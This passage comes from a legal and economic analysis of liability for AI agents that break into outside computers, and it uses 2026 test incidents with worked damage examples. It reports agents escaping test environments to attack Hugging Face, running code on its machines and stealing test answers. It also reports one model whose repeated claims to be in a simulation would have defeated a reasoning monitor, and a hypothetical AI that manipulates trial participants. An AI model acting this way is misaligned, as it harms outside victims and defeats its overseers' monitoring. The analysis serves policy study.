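| Strict liability, every intrusion traced | $2.0m | $1.8m |
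| Strict liability, one in four traced | $0.5m | $1.2m |
| Negligence, every intrusion traced | $2.0m | $1.0m |
| Negligence, one in four traced | $0.5m | $1.0m |

Negligence loses somewhat less of its deterrent effect than strict liability does as tracing gets worse. Under negligence, a provider that buys the safeguard owes no damages, whereas under strict liability it still pays for some of the remaining intrusions. In this example, the provider buys the safeguard under negligence if victims trace more than half of the intrusions, but under strict liability only if they trace more than about 83%. This advantage assumes that every victim who identifies the provider can also prove that it was careless, and it disappears if half of them fail to.

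### Proving that the provider caused the harm

Courts usually start with the but-for test, which asks whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. The answer is easy in the testing case, because Hugging Face would not have suffered this attack if OpenAI hadn't run its agents. It is harder in cases of misuse. If a hacker used a model to write part of a malicious program, the provider can argue, even under strict liability, that the hacker would have managed without it.

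Under negligence, the victim must also show that the provider's carelessness caused the harm, not just that its model did. Weil considers this a reason to prefer strict liability. Suppose a provider tests a model too little before releasing it, and the model's bad advice injures someone. The victim has to prove that more testing would have prevented the injury, perhaps by leading the provider to delay the release or add a safeguard. Ramakrishnan summarises Weil as arguing that this may be difficult because nobody can trace the cause through the model's inner workings.

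The Hugging Face attack shows how a provider could use this requirement. On June 27, OpenAI's staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym test but advised against stopping it, saying there was no need. On July 5, they found that agents had taken control of Artifactory, the program that supplied the test machines with software. They took it offline, blocked the known weaknesses and resumed testing on July 7. The next day, agents began using a different flaw to reach the internet.

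OpenAI has acknowledged that, in hindsight, it could have responded faster to some early signals. But it could argue in court that a faster response in June would only have closed the first hole sooner. Hugging Face could reply that a careful company would have paused the tests altogether, which would have prevented the July attack. Hugging Face's chances of proving causation would therefore depend on which mistake it alleged.

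Ramakrishnan responds to Weil that courts often relax this proof when requiring it would defeat a whole class of deserving claims. For example, when a company fails to warn of a danger, some courts presume that the victim would have heeded a warning. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi ruled that when an act is careless because it makes a particular kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a court or jury may conclude that the carelessness caused it.

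In a more striking case, *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a ship's captain chose not to attempt a rescue after discovering that a sailor had fallen overboard, because the crew had last seen the man more than five hours earlier. The company had to pay full damages, although nobody could show that a search would probably have saved him. Herbosch similarly compares AI cases with medical malpractice, where courts already deal with uncertainty about whether better treatment would have helped.

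Under Calabresi's rule, most victims of the 2026 tests should have little trouble proving causation. Leaving a hacking test connected to the internet is careless precisely because the model might attack an outsider. Ramakrishnan adds that judges tend to be more lenient about causation when they see strong evidence of carelessness. He speculates that if strict liability made carelessness irrelevant, judges might dismiss more claims for lack of causal proof.

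A provider can also rerun the same model under different conditions, which can give courts evidence they can't get from human wrongdoers. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Opus 4.7 intrusion with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Anthropic also checked its newer safeguards against the intrusions. Filters that ship with one of its released models would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth, but a monitor that reads models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because of the model's repeated claims to be in a simulation.

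A victim's lawyer could use such experiments to prove that a missing precaution would have worked, but would need the provider's cooperation or a court order to get the model and the transcripts. The extra causation requirement is therefore a modest obstacle in the testing case. It is a bigger obstacle for a victim who argues that the provider should have trained a released model differently, because the better-trained model may not exist to be tested.

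### Dividing the bill

Several companies' mistakes contributed to the 2026 intrusions. OpenAI's agents got out through a flaw in software made by JFrog. They launched part of the attack from an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open without a login. They also exploited weaknesses in Hugging Face's own systems. In *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, Gold quotes a Meta spokesperson who blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Sabin cites a source who said the AI companies and Irregular hadn't fully agreed on procedures and safeguards.

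Suppose a jury attributes 70% of a $200,000 loss to a provider and 30% to its testing contractor. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect all $200,000 from the provider, which can then seek $60,000 from the contractor through a claim called contribution. If the contractor is bankrupt, the provider bears the contractor's share. Many American states have restricted joint and several liability, so in some of them the victim could collect only $140,000 from the provider and would have to pursue the contractor for the rest.

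The choice of rule matters even more when one wrongdoer is a criminal nobody can find. If a jury attributed 90% of the same loss to a foreign hacker, a provider liable only for its own share would pay $20,000, but under joint and several liability it would pay the full $200,000. Porcaro's proposal to make the host and the user jointly liable would therefore leave the host paying for most attacks by foreign criminals.

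A provider might also argue that the hacker's deliberate choice relieves it of all liability. Ramakrishnan notes that courts sometimes excuse defendants on such grounds, but often refuse when someone steals a dangerous thing that the defendant should have guarded. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), Florida's supreme court recognised that whoever holds anthrax has a duty to guard against its theft and criminal use. The Second Restatement similarly provides that a crime doesn't excuse a defendant if the likelihood of such a crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless.

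That reasoning would cover a model stolen from a provider's poorly protected computers. It less clearly covers a customer who uses a hosted model to hack, because the provider sold him access to a product with many lawful uses. The victim would have a better argument if the provider had ignored signs of an attack in that customer's account.

Providers can also pass the cost on by contract, for example by requiring business customers to reimburse any damages their agents cause. Such terms don't bind the victim, who never agreed to them and can still sue the provider. In *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, Gabison and Xian (2025) point out that providers can't anticipate how customers will use their agents and may not want to bear a risk they can't measure. Drawing on the economist Ronald Coase, they argue that providers and users should divide this risk by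 contract, once legislators and courts have made clear who is liable in the first place.

Whether such contracts preserve deterrence depends on how well customers understand the risk. If the careful provider in the worked example shifted its remaining $0.8 million of liability to well-informed customers, they would insist on paying $0.8 million less for the agents, and the provider would gain nothing. If customers ignored the terms or underestimated the risk, the provider would keep most of that money and have less reason to make its agents safer. A customer's promise to reimburse the provider is also worth no more than the customer can pay, and Andrew, the man who wanted a gym class, could hardly cover a $200,000 loss.

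### Who can prevent an intrusion most cheaply

Economists often recommend that the party able to prevent a harm at the lowest cost should pay for it. According to Gabison and Xian, this principle favours holding providers liable, because users may be unable to spot a defect in an agent or change how it works. Anat Lior, a law scholar at Drexel University, told Axios that the leading AI companies are often best placed to bear primary responsibility. She would also give hosts and deployers a share when their choices contribute to the harm.

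In the testing case, both the provider and its contractor can easily check for an open internet connection. The contractor, Irregular, may have been able to fix the problem most easily, since one correction there would have protected outsiders from several companies' models. But it still makes sense for victims to collect from the provider, which chose the contractor and can usually better afford to pay. The provider can then insist on better procedures in its contract. Anthropic already requires outside testers to meet certain conditions before they run its unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

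Responsibility is more evenly divided when an agent breaks into a system during a customer's task. The provider can train its models to stop when a website refuses them access, which protects outsiders whoever the customer is. The deployer can restrict which accounts an agent may use, or require a person to approve cancellations. An ordinary customer can do little more than give clear instructions. But a business that gives an agent its passwords and never checks its work may be able to prevent harm more easily than the provider can. Gabison and Xian note that such a business could also be liable for negligent supervision. If the provider always bore the whole cost, the business would have less reason to be careful, so the provider should be able to claim contribution from it.

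In the misuse case, the hacker could prevent the harm simply by not attacking, but the law can't reach many hackers. The host is often the next-best party to hold responsible because it can watch for suspicious patterns across all its customers, though it may have to act quickly. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes an attacker who assembled a team of agents from an AI coding chatbot and a set of instructions. The agents compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours, so a weekly review of the logs would have come too late.

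The provider of an open-weight model has to take most of its precautions before release. It can test the model, try to limit its hacking skills, or decide not to publish it. After release, only whoever runs the model can control its access to other systems, although a company renting out the computers may be able to cut off a customer it knows is attacking someone.

### Open-weight models and foreign providers

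Victims of an intrusion that used an open-weight model will often be unable to prove which model the attacker used, so a provider can reduce its expected damages by releasing its model's weights openly, even though this is riskier. Ramakrishnan argues that this incentive exists under both strict liability and negligence, but that only negligence counteracts it, because a court may find the open release itself careless.

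Suppose a careful provider hosts a model that causes $0.8 million of harm a year, and victims can trace half of that harm to the provider. If the provider released the model openly, the harm would rise to $2 million, but victims could trace only a tenth of it. Under strict liability, the provider would expect to pay $0.4 million as a host and $0.2 million after an open release, so the more harmful choice would be cheaper. Under negligence, it would owe nothing as a careful host and up to $0.2 million after a careless release.

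This incentive is probably too weak to change the plans of a company that earns most of its money from hosting. The provider in the worked example would risk $1.5 million of income to save $0.2 million in damages. The incentive could matter more to a company that earns little from hosting or already wants other developers to build on its model.

Courts have worked around a similar problem before. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's supreme court let a woman whose mother had taken the drug DES during pregnancy sue several manufacturers, although she couldn't identify which one had made the pills. Each company's share of the damages depended on its share of the market.

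That solution would work poorly for open-weight models. The manufacturers in *Sindell* made essentially the same drug, whereas models differ greatly in their hacking skills and safeguards. If courts divided damages by number of downloads, the provider of a popular but harmless model would pay for attacks that only a competitor's model could have carried out. A provider would also save very little by making its own model safer.

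A foreign provider may escape liability even when the victim can identify its model. An American court needs jurisdiction over the company, and the victim needs to find assets to collect from. Both may be possible if the company does business in the United States, such as selling access to American customers. A company that only publishes its model's weights from abroad may have no such ties, and the courts of its own country may refuse to enforce an American judgment. Even if the AI LEAD Act made foreign developers appoint an American agent to accept legal papers, a victim might still be unable to collect.

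Strict liability could also put American providers at a disadvantage. They would have to include expected damages in their prices, while a foreign provider beyond the courts' reach would not. Some customers would switch to the foreign models, whose provider would have no reason to fear claims over intrusions. Courts could partly address this by holding deployers liable for the models they run, because an American deployer is usually easier to sue than a foreign provider. But this wouldn't help the victim of a criminal who downloads the same model and runs it at home.

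## Recoverable losses, insolvency and insurance

A victim that has traced an intrusion and proved who caused it can still recover only the kinds of loss that the law recognises, and strict liability doesn't by itself expand them. Much of what victims spend on small intrusions isn't recoverable. After a catastrophe, the provider might owe more in damages than its assets are worth.

### What a hacked company loses

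Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, chose not to sue OpenAI over the July attack. TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) reports that he instead asked for $100 million in computing power and complete records of what the agents had done. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had agreed to neither request by July 27.

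In September a different plaintiff sued OpenAI over the attack. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) describes the plaintiff as a public interest law group. The group wants a court order against further hacking, and OpenAI calls the suit meritless, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026). A court order might make OpenAI more careful, but it wouldn't pay for Hugging Face's clean-up.

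If Hugging Face did sue for damages, it would probably get far less than $100 million. In the worked example from earlier sections, each intrusion cost $200,000. Suppose that sum breaks down as follows.

| Victim's loss | Hypothetical amount | Does an ordinary tort claim cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time and outside specialists to investigate | $90,000 | Usually not, if the intruder damaged nothing |
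| Restoring deleted data and damaged machines | $30,000 | Probably |
| Business lost while those machines are down | $20,000 | Probably, if the victim owns the machines |
| Loss of confidentiality in copied data | $40,000 | Not as damage to property, though privacy or trade-secret law may help |
| Compensation the victim owes its own customers | $20,000 | Usually not |

On these assumptions the victim recovers $50,000 and bears the other $150,000. An award of $50,000 is too small to make the provider buy the $1 million safeguard in the example. The safeguard prevents six intrusions a year, so it would save a strictly liable provider only $300,000 in damages, even if victims traced every intrusion. Courts would have to award about $167,000 per intrusion to make the safeguard worth buying. A negligence rule would not lead the provider to buy it either, because a provider without the safeguard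 would expect to pay $500,000 a year, half the cost of the safeguard.

### Why courts leave out purely financial losses

In *Robins Dry Dock & Repair Co. v. Flint* (1927), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against people who had hired a steamship and lost the use of it for two weeks because a dry dock carelessly damaged its propeller. They didn't own the ship, and Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that someone who damages another person's property isn't liable to others merely because they had a contract with the owner.

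In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court applied similar reasoning to careless statements. An accounting firm had prepared an inaccurate audit report, and a lender who relied on it lost money. Judge Benjamin Cardozo rejected the lender's negligence claim because he feared that a single mistake could otherwise expose accountants to claims of any size from any number of people.

Both cases illustrate the rule on pure economic loss, under which strangers can't recover for purely financial harm unless a contract or some other special relationship protects them. Ramakrishnan shows how far the rule goes with a hypothetical stock trader whose trained parrot escapes and makes plausible remarks about the markets. A listener who buys shares on the parrot's advice and loses her money can't sue the trader, even if he could have foreseen all of it. Ramakrishnan thinks an AI agent that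 defrauds people is obviously different from a talking parrot, but he finds nothing in the existing rule that distinguishes them.

If an agent wrecks a company's server, the economic loss rule doesn't apply, and the company can usually claim for lost sales as well as for repairs. But businesses that relied on the company's service are in the same position as the charterers of the *Bjornefjord*, who couldn't recover for losing the use of the damaged ship.

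Part of this rule has a reasonable economic argument behind it. When a hacked company loses a week's sales, a competitor may gain many of them, so society loses less than the victim does. Making the provider pay the full amount could then deter too much. This argument doesn't apply to investigation costs. The specialists who spend a month examining logs could have spent it on other work, and no competitor's gain offsets that loss. Investigation costs are among the most important losses to include for deterrence.

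A contract can also limit damages. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike caused a computer outage that led Delta Air Lines to cancel 7,000 flights. Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reports that a Georgia judge let Delta pursue a claim of gross negligence. A claim for computer trespass also survived. But Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* reports that the judge applied the economic loss rule to other claims, because two sophisticated companies could have written their contract to avoid the rule. CrowdStrike also relied on a clause limiting its liability, and CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* mentions a possible cap in the single-digit millions of dollars.

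A stranger whose computer an AI agent has entered isn't bound by such a cap, but can't sue for breach of contract either, and so has to rely on tort law or a statute.

### When meddling with a computer counts as damage

American courts have applied trespass to chattels, the tort of interfering with other people's belongings, to computers. The leading case in California is *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). Kourosh Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, sent six emails over 21 months criticising the company's employment practices, each to thousands of its staff. Intel's technicians spent time trying to block the emails, but he got round the blocks by using different computers. Intel dropped its claim for damages and asked only for an order to stop him.

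Two lower courts sided with Intel, but the state's supreme court ruled against it, holding that an electronic message is a trespass only if it damages the computer or impairs its functioning. Intel's computers had worked as intended, and the time its employees lost wasn't an injury to the machines. The court compared the messages to an unpleasant letter, which may distress the reader but doesn't harm the mailbox. It also noted that harmless meddling with someone's belongings, unlike trespass on land, doesn't entitle the owner even to a token award.

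In *Casillas v. Berkshire Hathaway Homestate Insurance Company* (2022), a California appeals court applied the same requirement to hacking, although Hamidi, unlike a hacker, hadn't broken through any security. Two people alleged that investigators working for insurance companies had attacked a legal-services firm's computers almost daily for 15 months and copied about 33,000 litigation files, including theirs. They conceded that the copying had corrupted nothing and that they could still use their files. The court held that the alleged hacking, even if it happened, wasn't trespass to chattels.

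If a model broke into a company's server, copied the answers to a test and left everything working, the company would have no trespass claim in California, however much it spent on finding out what had happened. Ramakrishnan considers a similar case, in which a model repeatedly enters a database without damaging it and the owner spends heavily on understanding the threat. He concludes that tort law offers the owner no redress. Strict liability wouldn't help, because it removes the need to prove that the provider was careless but doesn't make this kind of loss recoverable.

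Part of the Hugging Face attack fits this description, since METR found that stealing answers was one of the agents' aims. But the agents also ran their own code on 41 of the company's workers. In *Hamidi*, the court accepted earlier rulings against senders of junk email that used up storage space and processing power, and Hugging Face could argue that the agents did much the same. It could also argue that a hijacked machine is unusable until someone rebuilds it. The records that Claude Opus 4.7 deleted would be an even better example of damage.

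Even then, trespass to chattels requires an intentional interference, and OpenAI didn't intend its agents to enter Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face would have to persuade a court to attribute the agents' intentions to OpenAI, as vicarious liability would. Otherwise it would have to sue for negligence and prove damage to its property.

The *Casillas* court left open whether the plaintiffs could have sued for invasion of privacy or under California's computer-crime statute. It cited a federal case in which a woman whose keystrokes had been secretly recorded by software lost her trespass claim, but her privacy claim survived. A privacy claim suits a person better than a company, which would more likely turn to trade-secret law or to computer-crime statutes, some of which count investigation costs as losses but require a minimum loss. Ramakrishnan also proposes that courts extend the duty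 of care to some purely financial harm. It would be simplest for a strict liability statute to list the losses it covers, starting with the costs of investigation and repair.

### A fixed sum for each intrusion

A legislature could also set statutory damages, a fixed sum for each violation, so that victims would not have to prove their losses. American copyright law already does this, with awards that usually range from $750 to $30,000 per work.

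Suppose a statute charged the provider $5,000 for each computer its model entered without permission. OpenAI would owe $205,000 for the 41 workers at Hugging Face, and Anthropic would owe $75,000 for the 15 systems that ran Claude Mythos 5's malicious package. Nobody would have to argue about whether staff time is property. The provider would also have a reason to stop an agent early, since each further machine would cost it another $5,000.

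The fixed sums would often be out of proportion to the harm, though. A provider would owe $5,000 whether its model read a hospital's entire patient database on one server or moved someone up a gym's waiting list. A charge for each record would suit the hospital case better, but it could turn a brief look at a large customer database into a bill for hundreds of millions of dollars. A legislature could reduce both problems by letting victims choose between the fixed sum and their proven losses, and by capping the total.

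The U.S. Constitution limits such awards only loosely. In *St. Louis, Iron Mountain & Southern Railway v. Williams* (1919), the Supreme Court upheld a $75 penalty for overcharging a passenger by 66 cents. *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) sets a more practical limit by requiring people who sue in federal court to have suffered concrete harm, even if a statute entitles them to money. A company that paid for an investigation should meet that test fairly easily, but a person whose name an agent saw in a database might not, and would then need a state court with a looser rule.

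### Multiplying damages to make up for missing claims

When victims trace only some intrusions, a court can restore the deterrent by awarding higher damages for those they do trace. A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell developed this idea in *Punitive Damages* (1998). If p is the chance that an injurer has to pay for a harm H, total damages should be H/p, of which H is compensation and the rest is punitive.

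In the worked example, a careful provider still causes four intrusions a year, each costing $200,000. If victims trace one in four, the court would award $800,000 in that case, of which $600,000 would be punitive. The provider would pay nothing for the other three, so its yearly bill would equal the $800,000 of harm it caused. If a provider always reported its own intrusions to the victims, p would be close to one and the court would add little or nothing in punitive damages.

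American law doesn't use punitive damages to make up for victims who never find the provider that harmed them. The Second Restatement allows punitive damages only for outrageous conduct, such as reckless indifference to other people's rights, so a court couldn't multiply the damages owed by a provider that took reasonable care. This is a serious problem for strict liability, because its main advantage over negligence is that it makes providers pay for harm that occurs despite reasonable care.

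Even when the provider was reckless, the Constitution limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable. A ratio of nine to one would make up for a tracing rate of 10%, but not one much lower. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the court also barred juries from punishing a company for harm it did to people outside the lawsuit. A defendant could object that Polinsky and Shavell's extra $600,000 is such a punishment, because it represents the harm from three intrusions whose victims never sued.

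The multiplier also works only if the compensation it multiplies covers the victim's full loss. If the victim can recover only $50,000 of its $200,000 loss, multiplying by four produces $200,000 instead of $800,000. If the intruder took only test answers and the victim can recover nothing, the award is zero whatever the multiplier.

A legislature could avoid the recklessness requirement by writing a damages multiplier into a statute, as antitrust law does by automatically tripling a successful plaintiff's damages. Tripling would be about right if victims traced a third of all intrusions, but it would overcharge a provider for an intrusion that was certain to be discovered.

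### When a catastrophe costs more than the provider owns

A company can't lose more than it has. Ramakrishnan imagines a provider worth less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The other is more profitable but carries a 1% risk of causing $5 trillion of damage. Under strict liability the provider has no financial reason to choose the safer release, because either disaster would bankrupt it.

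In Ramakrishnan's more detailed example, a provider has $5 billion in assets, and its model might cause a catastrophe costing $200 billion. The risk is 2% without special precautions. The provider can choose a basic, advanced or comprehensive safety regime, each costing more than the last and reducing the risk further.

| Safety regime | Cost | Risk of catastrophe | Cost of the regime plus expected harm to society | Strictly liable provider's expected cost |
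|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4,000m | $100m |
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $2,010m | $60m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $1,050m | $75m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $400m | $205m |

The comprehensive regime is best for society, but a strictly liable provider picks the basic one. Moving from the basic to the advanced regime would cost the provider another $40 million and reduce the expected harm to society by $1 billion. Because the provider has only $5 billion to lose, its own expected loss would fall by just $25 million.

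Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better in these conditions because a provider can escape liability by taking enough care. If courts required the advanced regime, a provider that adopted it would spend $50 million and owe nothing after a disaster. The basic regime would have an expected cost of $60 million, including the risk of losing everything. He adds that under negligence, but not strict liability, a company's lawyers can tell its leadership that good safety practice offers some protection from ruin.

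The advantage is smaller than Ramakrishnan suggests, at least on his own figures. He writes that negligence would give the provider a significant incentive to adopt either of the two stronger regimes. But if courts required the comprehensive regime, which would cost $200 million, the provider would be better off with the basic regime and a 1% risk of bankruptcy, so the stricter requirement would lead it to take less care.

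The provider also has to trust the courts to rule in its favor if it adopts the advanced regime. If it expected to lose any case with only the basic regime, it would pay for the advanced regime only if that gave it a better than 60% chance of winning. Its chance might be lower than that before a jury considering $200 billion of damage.

Insolvency distorts the choice less as the provider gets richer. With the same costs and risks, a strictly liable provider would choose the advanced regime once it had more than $8 billion to lose, and the comprehensive one once it had more than $37.5 billion, even if it couldn't pay the full $200 billion.

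The largest providers are well above these thresholds. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024. Investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in October 2025, although a disaster would lower the value of its shares and so the amount they could raise to pay for the damage. None of the known intrusions of 2026 did nearly enough damage to bankrupt a leading provider. NotPetya, a malicious program that spread around the world in 2017, did about $10 billion of damage by the White House's estimate, and few cyberattacks have cost as much. Liability for that much damage would bankrupt the provider in Ramakrishnan's example, but not Google.

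For the leading providers, insolvency weakens strict liability's deterrent effect only for intrusions far worse than any so far, such as an attack that disabled power grids across a continent. For smaller companies, much smaller losses are enough to weaken it. A start-up with $2 million that runs agents on an open-weight model would lose the same $2 million whether an intrusion caused $10 million or $200 million in damage. The same problem arises with a large provider's subsidiary that has few assets, since courts usually don't hold a parent company liable for its subsidiary's debts.

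### Charging for near misses

Weil accepts that ordinary damages can't deter a disaster that would bankrupt the provider or leave no working courts. He proposes to charge the provider earlier, when its model does a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse. In his example, a drug company asks an AI system to run a clinical trial. The system can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. Weil would make the responsible company pay for their injuries, plus punitive damages for risking that a similar system would deceive people on a far larger scale.

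If there are N near misses for every catastrophe costing H, the provider should pay H/N for each near miss. For Ramakrishnan's $200 billion catastrophe and 1,000 near misses, that is $200 million each, which a company with $5 billion can pay. With only 10 near misses, the charge would be $20 billion, four times what the company owns. Weil acknowledges this limit, and also that a model might behave well until it had a chance to do serious damage, leaving no near misses to charge for. If near misses turned out to be rare, he would consider requiring government approval for new models as a backstop.

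The idea is promising for hacking because several intrusions in 2026 did limited damage. But a court would have to decide how close each one came to a catastrophe. If it thought that one in a thousand attacks like OpenAI's would cause $200 billion of harm, the charge would be $200 million. At one in a million, the charge would be $200,000. Nobody has the data to choose between those figures, and Weil himself calls for research on how to estimate them.

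Existing law on punitive damages fits this proposal even less well than it fits Polinsky and Shavell's. A $200 million charge on top of $1 million in compensation is a ratio of 200 to 1. The charge would also punish the provider for a risk that fell mostly on people outside the lawsuit. Under *Philip Morris*, a jury may consider danger to others in deciding how badly a company behaved, but it can't punish the company directly for their injuries. The victim would also have to show that the *provider* was reckless, so Anthropic's conclusion that its models had acted recklessly wouldn't be enough.

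A legislature could avoid some of these obstacles by making the charge a civil penalty that the provider pays to the state. The estimate would be just as difficult, but a specialised agency could make it once for each type of incident instead of leaving it to a different jury every time.

### How insurance could reward precautions

An insurer that has to pay for intrusions by a provider's AI systems has a reason to find out how likely those intrusions are. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring emerging risks from AI*, compare AI insurers with car insurers, which advise customers on safer driving and offer discounts for it. They suggest that AI insurers could tie premiums to safety standards and certification.

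In the worked example, an insurer covering all the harm would need to charge at least $2 million a year to a provider without the safeguard and $0.8 million to a provider with it. The safeguard costs $1 million, less than the $1.2 million discount, so the provider buys it. This works only if the insurer can check whether the safeguard is in place. Otherwise it has to charge the same premium either way, and an insured provider has less reason to be careful than an uninsured one. Insurers usually limit this problem by making the customer pay the first part of every claim.

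Unlike a court, an insurer can inspect a test environment before anything goes wrong. It could refuse cover until the provider had closed every route to the internet, or send its own testers to look for one. Insurers would find it harder to judge whether training had made a model cautious enough, for the same reasons courts would.

Insurers have so far preferred avoiding AI risks to pricing them. For years, ordinary business policies covered many AI losses because they didn't mention AI. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares this "silent AI" cover with the hacking losses that insurers unintentionally covered two decades ago, before they wrote exclusions and began selling separate cyber policies. Lyons thinks their present caution is rational. One faulty AI vision system on a production line can let through thousands of defective products before anyone notices, and insurers have few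 past losses on which to base a price. The same would be true of a model that tended to break into computers, because every customer would be using a copy of it.

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability cover. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) explains that the first removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, which includes libel. The second removes only personal and advertising injury, and the third removes injuries and damage caused by a company's products or completed work. A lawyer who handles insurance disputes told Jergler that more and more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the exclusions, but in July nobody yet knew how many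 would use them.

Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that by November the exclusions were also spreading to professional liability policies. Erin Kenneally, whose company DLTASKOP aims to help insurers price AI risks, says insurers are removing AI cover from their policies faster than they are adding it. She told Hinton (2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*) that most companies haven't bought a policy specifically for AI. She has a commercial interest in the problem, but Lucas and Jergler describe the same trend.

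Many insurance policies still don't mention AI. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports a warning that this omission could lead to disputes over cyber, professional and third-party claims. In September, the insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM described four kinds of AI loss, including a data breach and a faulty output that harms a third party. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) points out that their report doesn't say which policy would pay for each. If an AI agent broke into a stranger's computer, the loss could count as either a data breach or a faulty output.

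Some specialised cover exists. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering policies underwritten at Lloyd's of London for businesses facing claims over AI tools that performed badly. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources put the amount much lower. Either amount would easily pay for the losses from the intrusions of 2026, if the policy covered them, but would pay for almost none of the losses from a $200 billion catastrophe.

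The victim's own cyber insurance may matter more for small intrusions. These policies often pay for an investigation, and the insurer can then usually sue whoever caused the loss. An insurer with hundreds of hacked customers could pursue claims that no single victim would find worth suing over, and it might notice that several intrusions involved the same model. But the insurer can claim only what its customer could have claimed, so the rules on economic loss and trespass would limit it too.

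### Compulsory cover and the nuclear precedent

A legislature could make insurance compulsory, as most American states do for drivers. This would help victims collect from small providers and deployers, and companies that couldn't find an insurer would have to stop, or reduce their risk until one would cover them. Weil and colleagues recommend compulsory insurance for some uses of AI, but warn that a catastrophe costing hundreds of billions of dollars might be more than the insurance industry can cover.

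Compulsory insurance could still do a lot to deter hacking without covering that full amount. Suppose the provider in Ramakrishnan's example had to buy $35 billion of cover on top of its own $5 billion. If the premium equalled the expected claims, the provider would pay $350 million with the basic safety regime, $175 million with the advanced one and $35 million with the comprehensive one. The comprehensive regime would then be its cheapest choice overall. But $35 billion of cover for one company would be difficult to find. The reinsurer Munich Re estimated that cyber insurance premiums worldwide totalled only about $15 billion in 2024.

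The main American precedent for insuring such large risks is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which covers nuclear power plants. The operator of a large reactor must buy as much private insurance as the market offers, currently $500 million for each site. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's large reactors share the excess, up to roughly $158 million per reactor. Together the two layers provide about $16 billion. The act caps the industry's liability at that total and leaves Congress to decide how to handle further losses.

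Weil rejects this model for AI. He thinks a cap makes sense if the purpose of liability is to compensate victims, but not if it is to prevent catastrophes. He also argues that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, whereas nobody can yet write rules that would make frontier AI safe.

His objection is strongest for the richest companies. A $16 billion cap would reduce what Alphabet stands to lose, and so weaken its incentive to take care. For a provider with $5 billion, a requirement to carry insurance up to the same cap would increase the amount at stake. In Ramakrishnan's example, that increase would make the advanced regime cheaper than the basic one, but would not justify the cost of the comprehensive one. A legislature could get this benefit without the drawback by requiring a minimum amount of insurance and leaving liability above it uncapped.

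All providers could share the excess. If seven providers each promised $5 billion, victims would have a fund of $35 billion. But the provider that caused the disaster would pay only a seventh of it, so the fund would deter that provider much less than an insurance policy of the same size with a premium based on its own risk. The other six would have a strong reason to watch how it ran its tests, and they understand the technology better than most insurers do, but it might not want to let competitors see them.

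## Effects on useful capabilities, safety testing and disclosure

A provider that has to pay for intrusions can save money by preventing them. It can also save money by withdrawing a useful product, refusing more requests, searching its own records less often or not disclosing what it finds, but these responses can leave other people worse off.

### Benefits the provider is not paid for

The worked example has so far assumed that the provider's income reflects all the good its agents do. Hylton (2008) drops that assumption in *A Positive Theory of Strict Liability*, arguing that the choice between strict liability and negligence depends partly on whether people impose similar risks on one another, and partly on how much an activity benefits outsiders as well as endangering them. He thinks this explains why strict liability applies in limited areas of the law and isn't the general rule.

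Hylton's two considerations favour different liability rules for AI intrusions. The risk is one-sided, since OpenAI's systems were breaking into Hugging Face's and not the reverse, and that favours strict liability. But a general-purpose model may benefit many people who never pay for it, which favours negligence.

Ramakrishnan objects to strict liability mainly because providers are not paid for all the benefits their models create. The AI programming tutor whose pupil emptied a cryptocurrency wallet would also teach many honest people, and the users of their software would benefit too. The provider collects only its fees, a fraction of that value, but under strict liability it would pay for the whole theft. He thinks this imbalance is worse for general-purpose models because their benefits spread further than those of narrow models, such as ones that drive cars.

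The conclusion of the worked example can reverse if the agents also benefit people who don't pay for them. After buying the safeguard, the provider earns $0.5 million a year from its agents, which still cause $0.8 million of harm. If this outside benefit is worth $1 million a year, society is $0.7 million better off with the agents running, but a strictly liable provider would lose $0.3 million and so takes them offline. Taking them offline is a mistake for society whenever the outside benefit exceeds $0.3 million.

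| Rule (hypothetical, provider has bought the safeguard) | Provider's yearly result if it runs the agents | Provider's decision | Combined yearly result for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | +$0.5m | Run them | +$0.7m |
| Strict liability | −$0.3m | Stop | $0 |
| Strict liability plus a $1m subsidy for running them | +$0.7m | Run them | +$0.7m |

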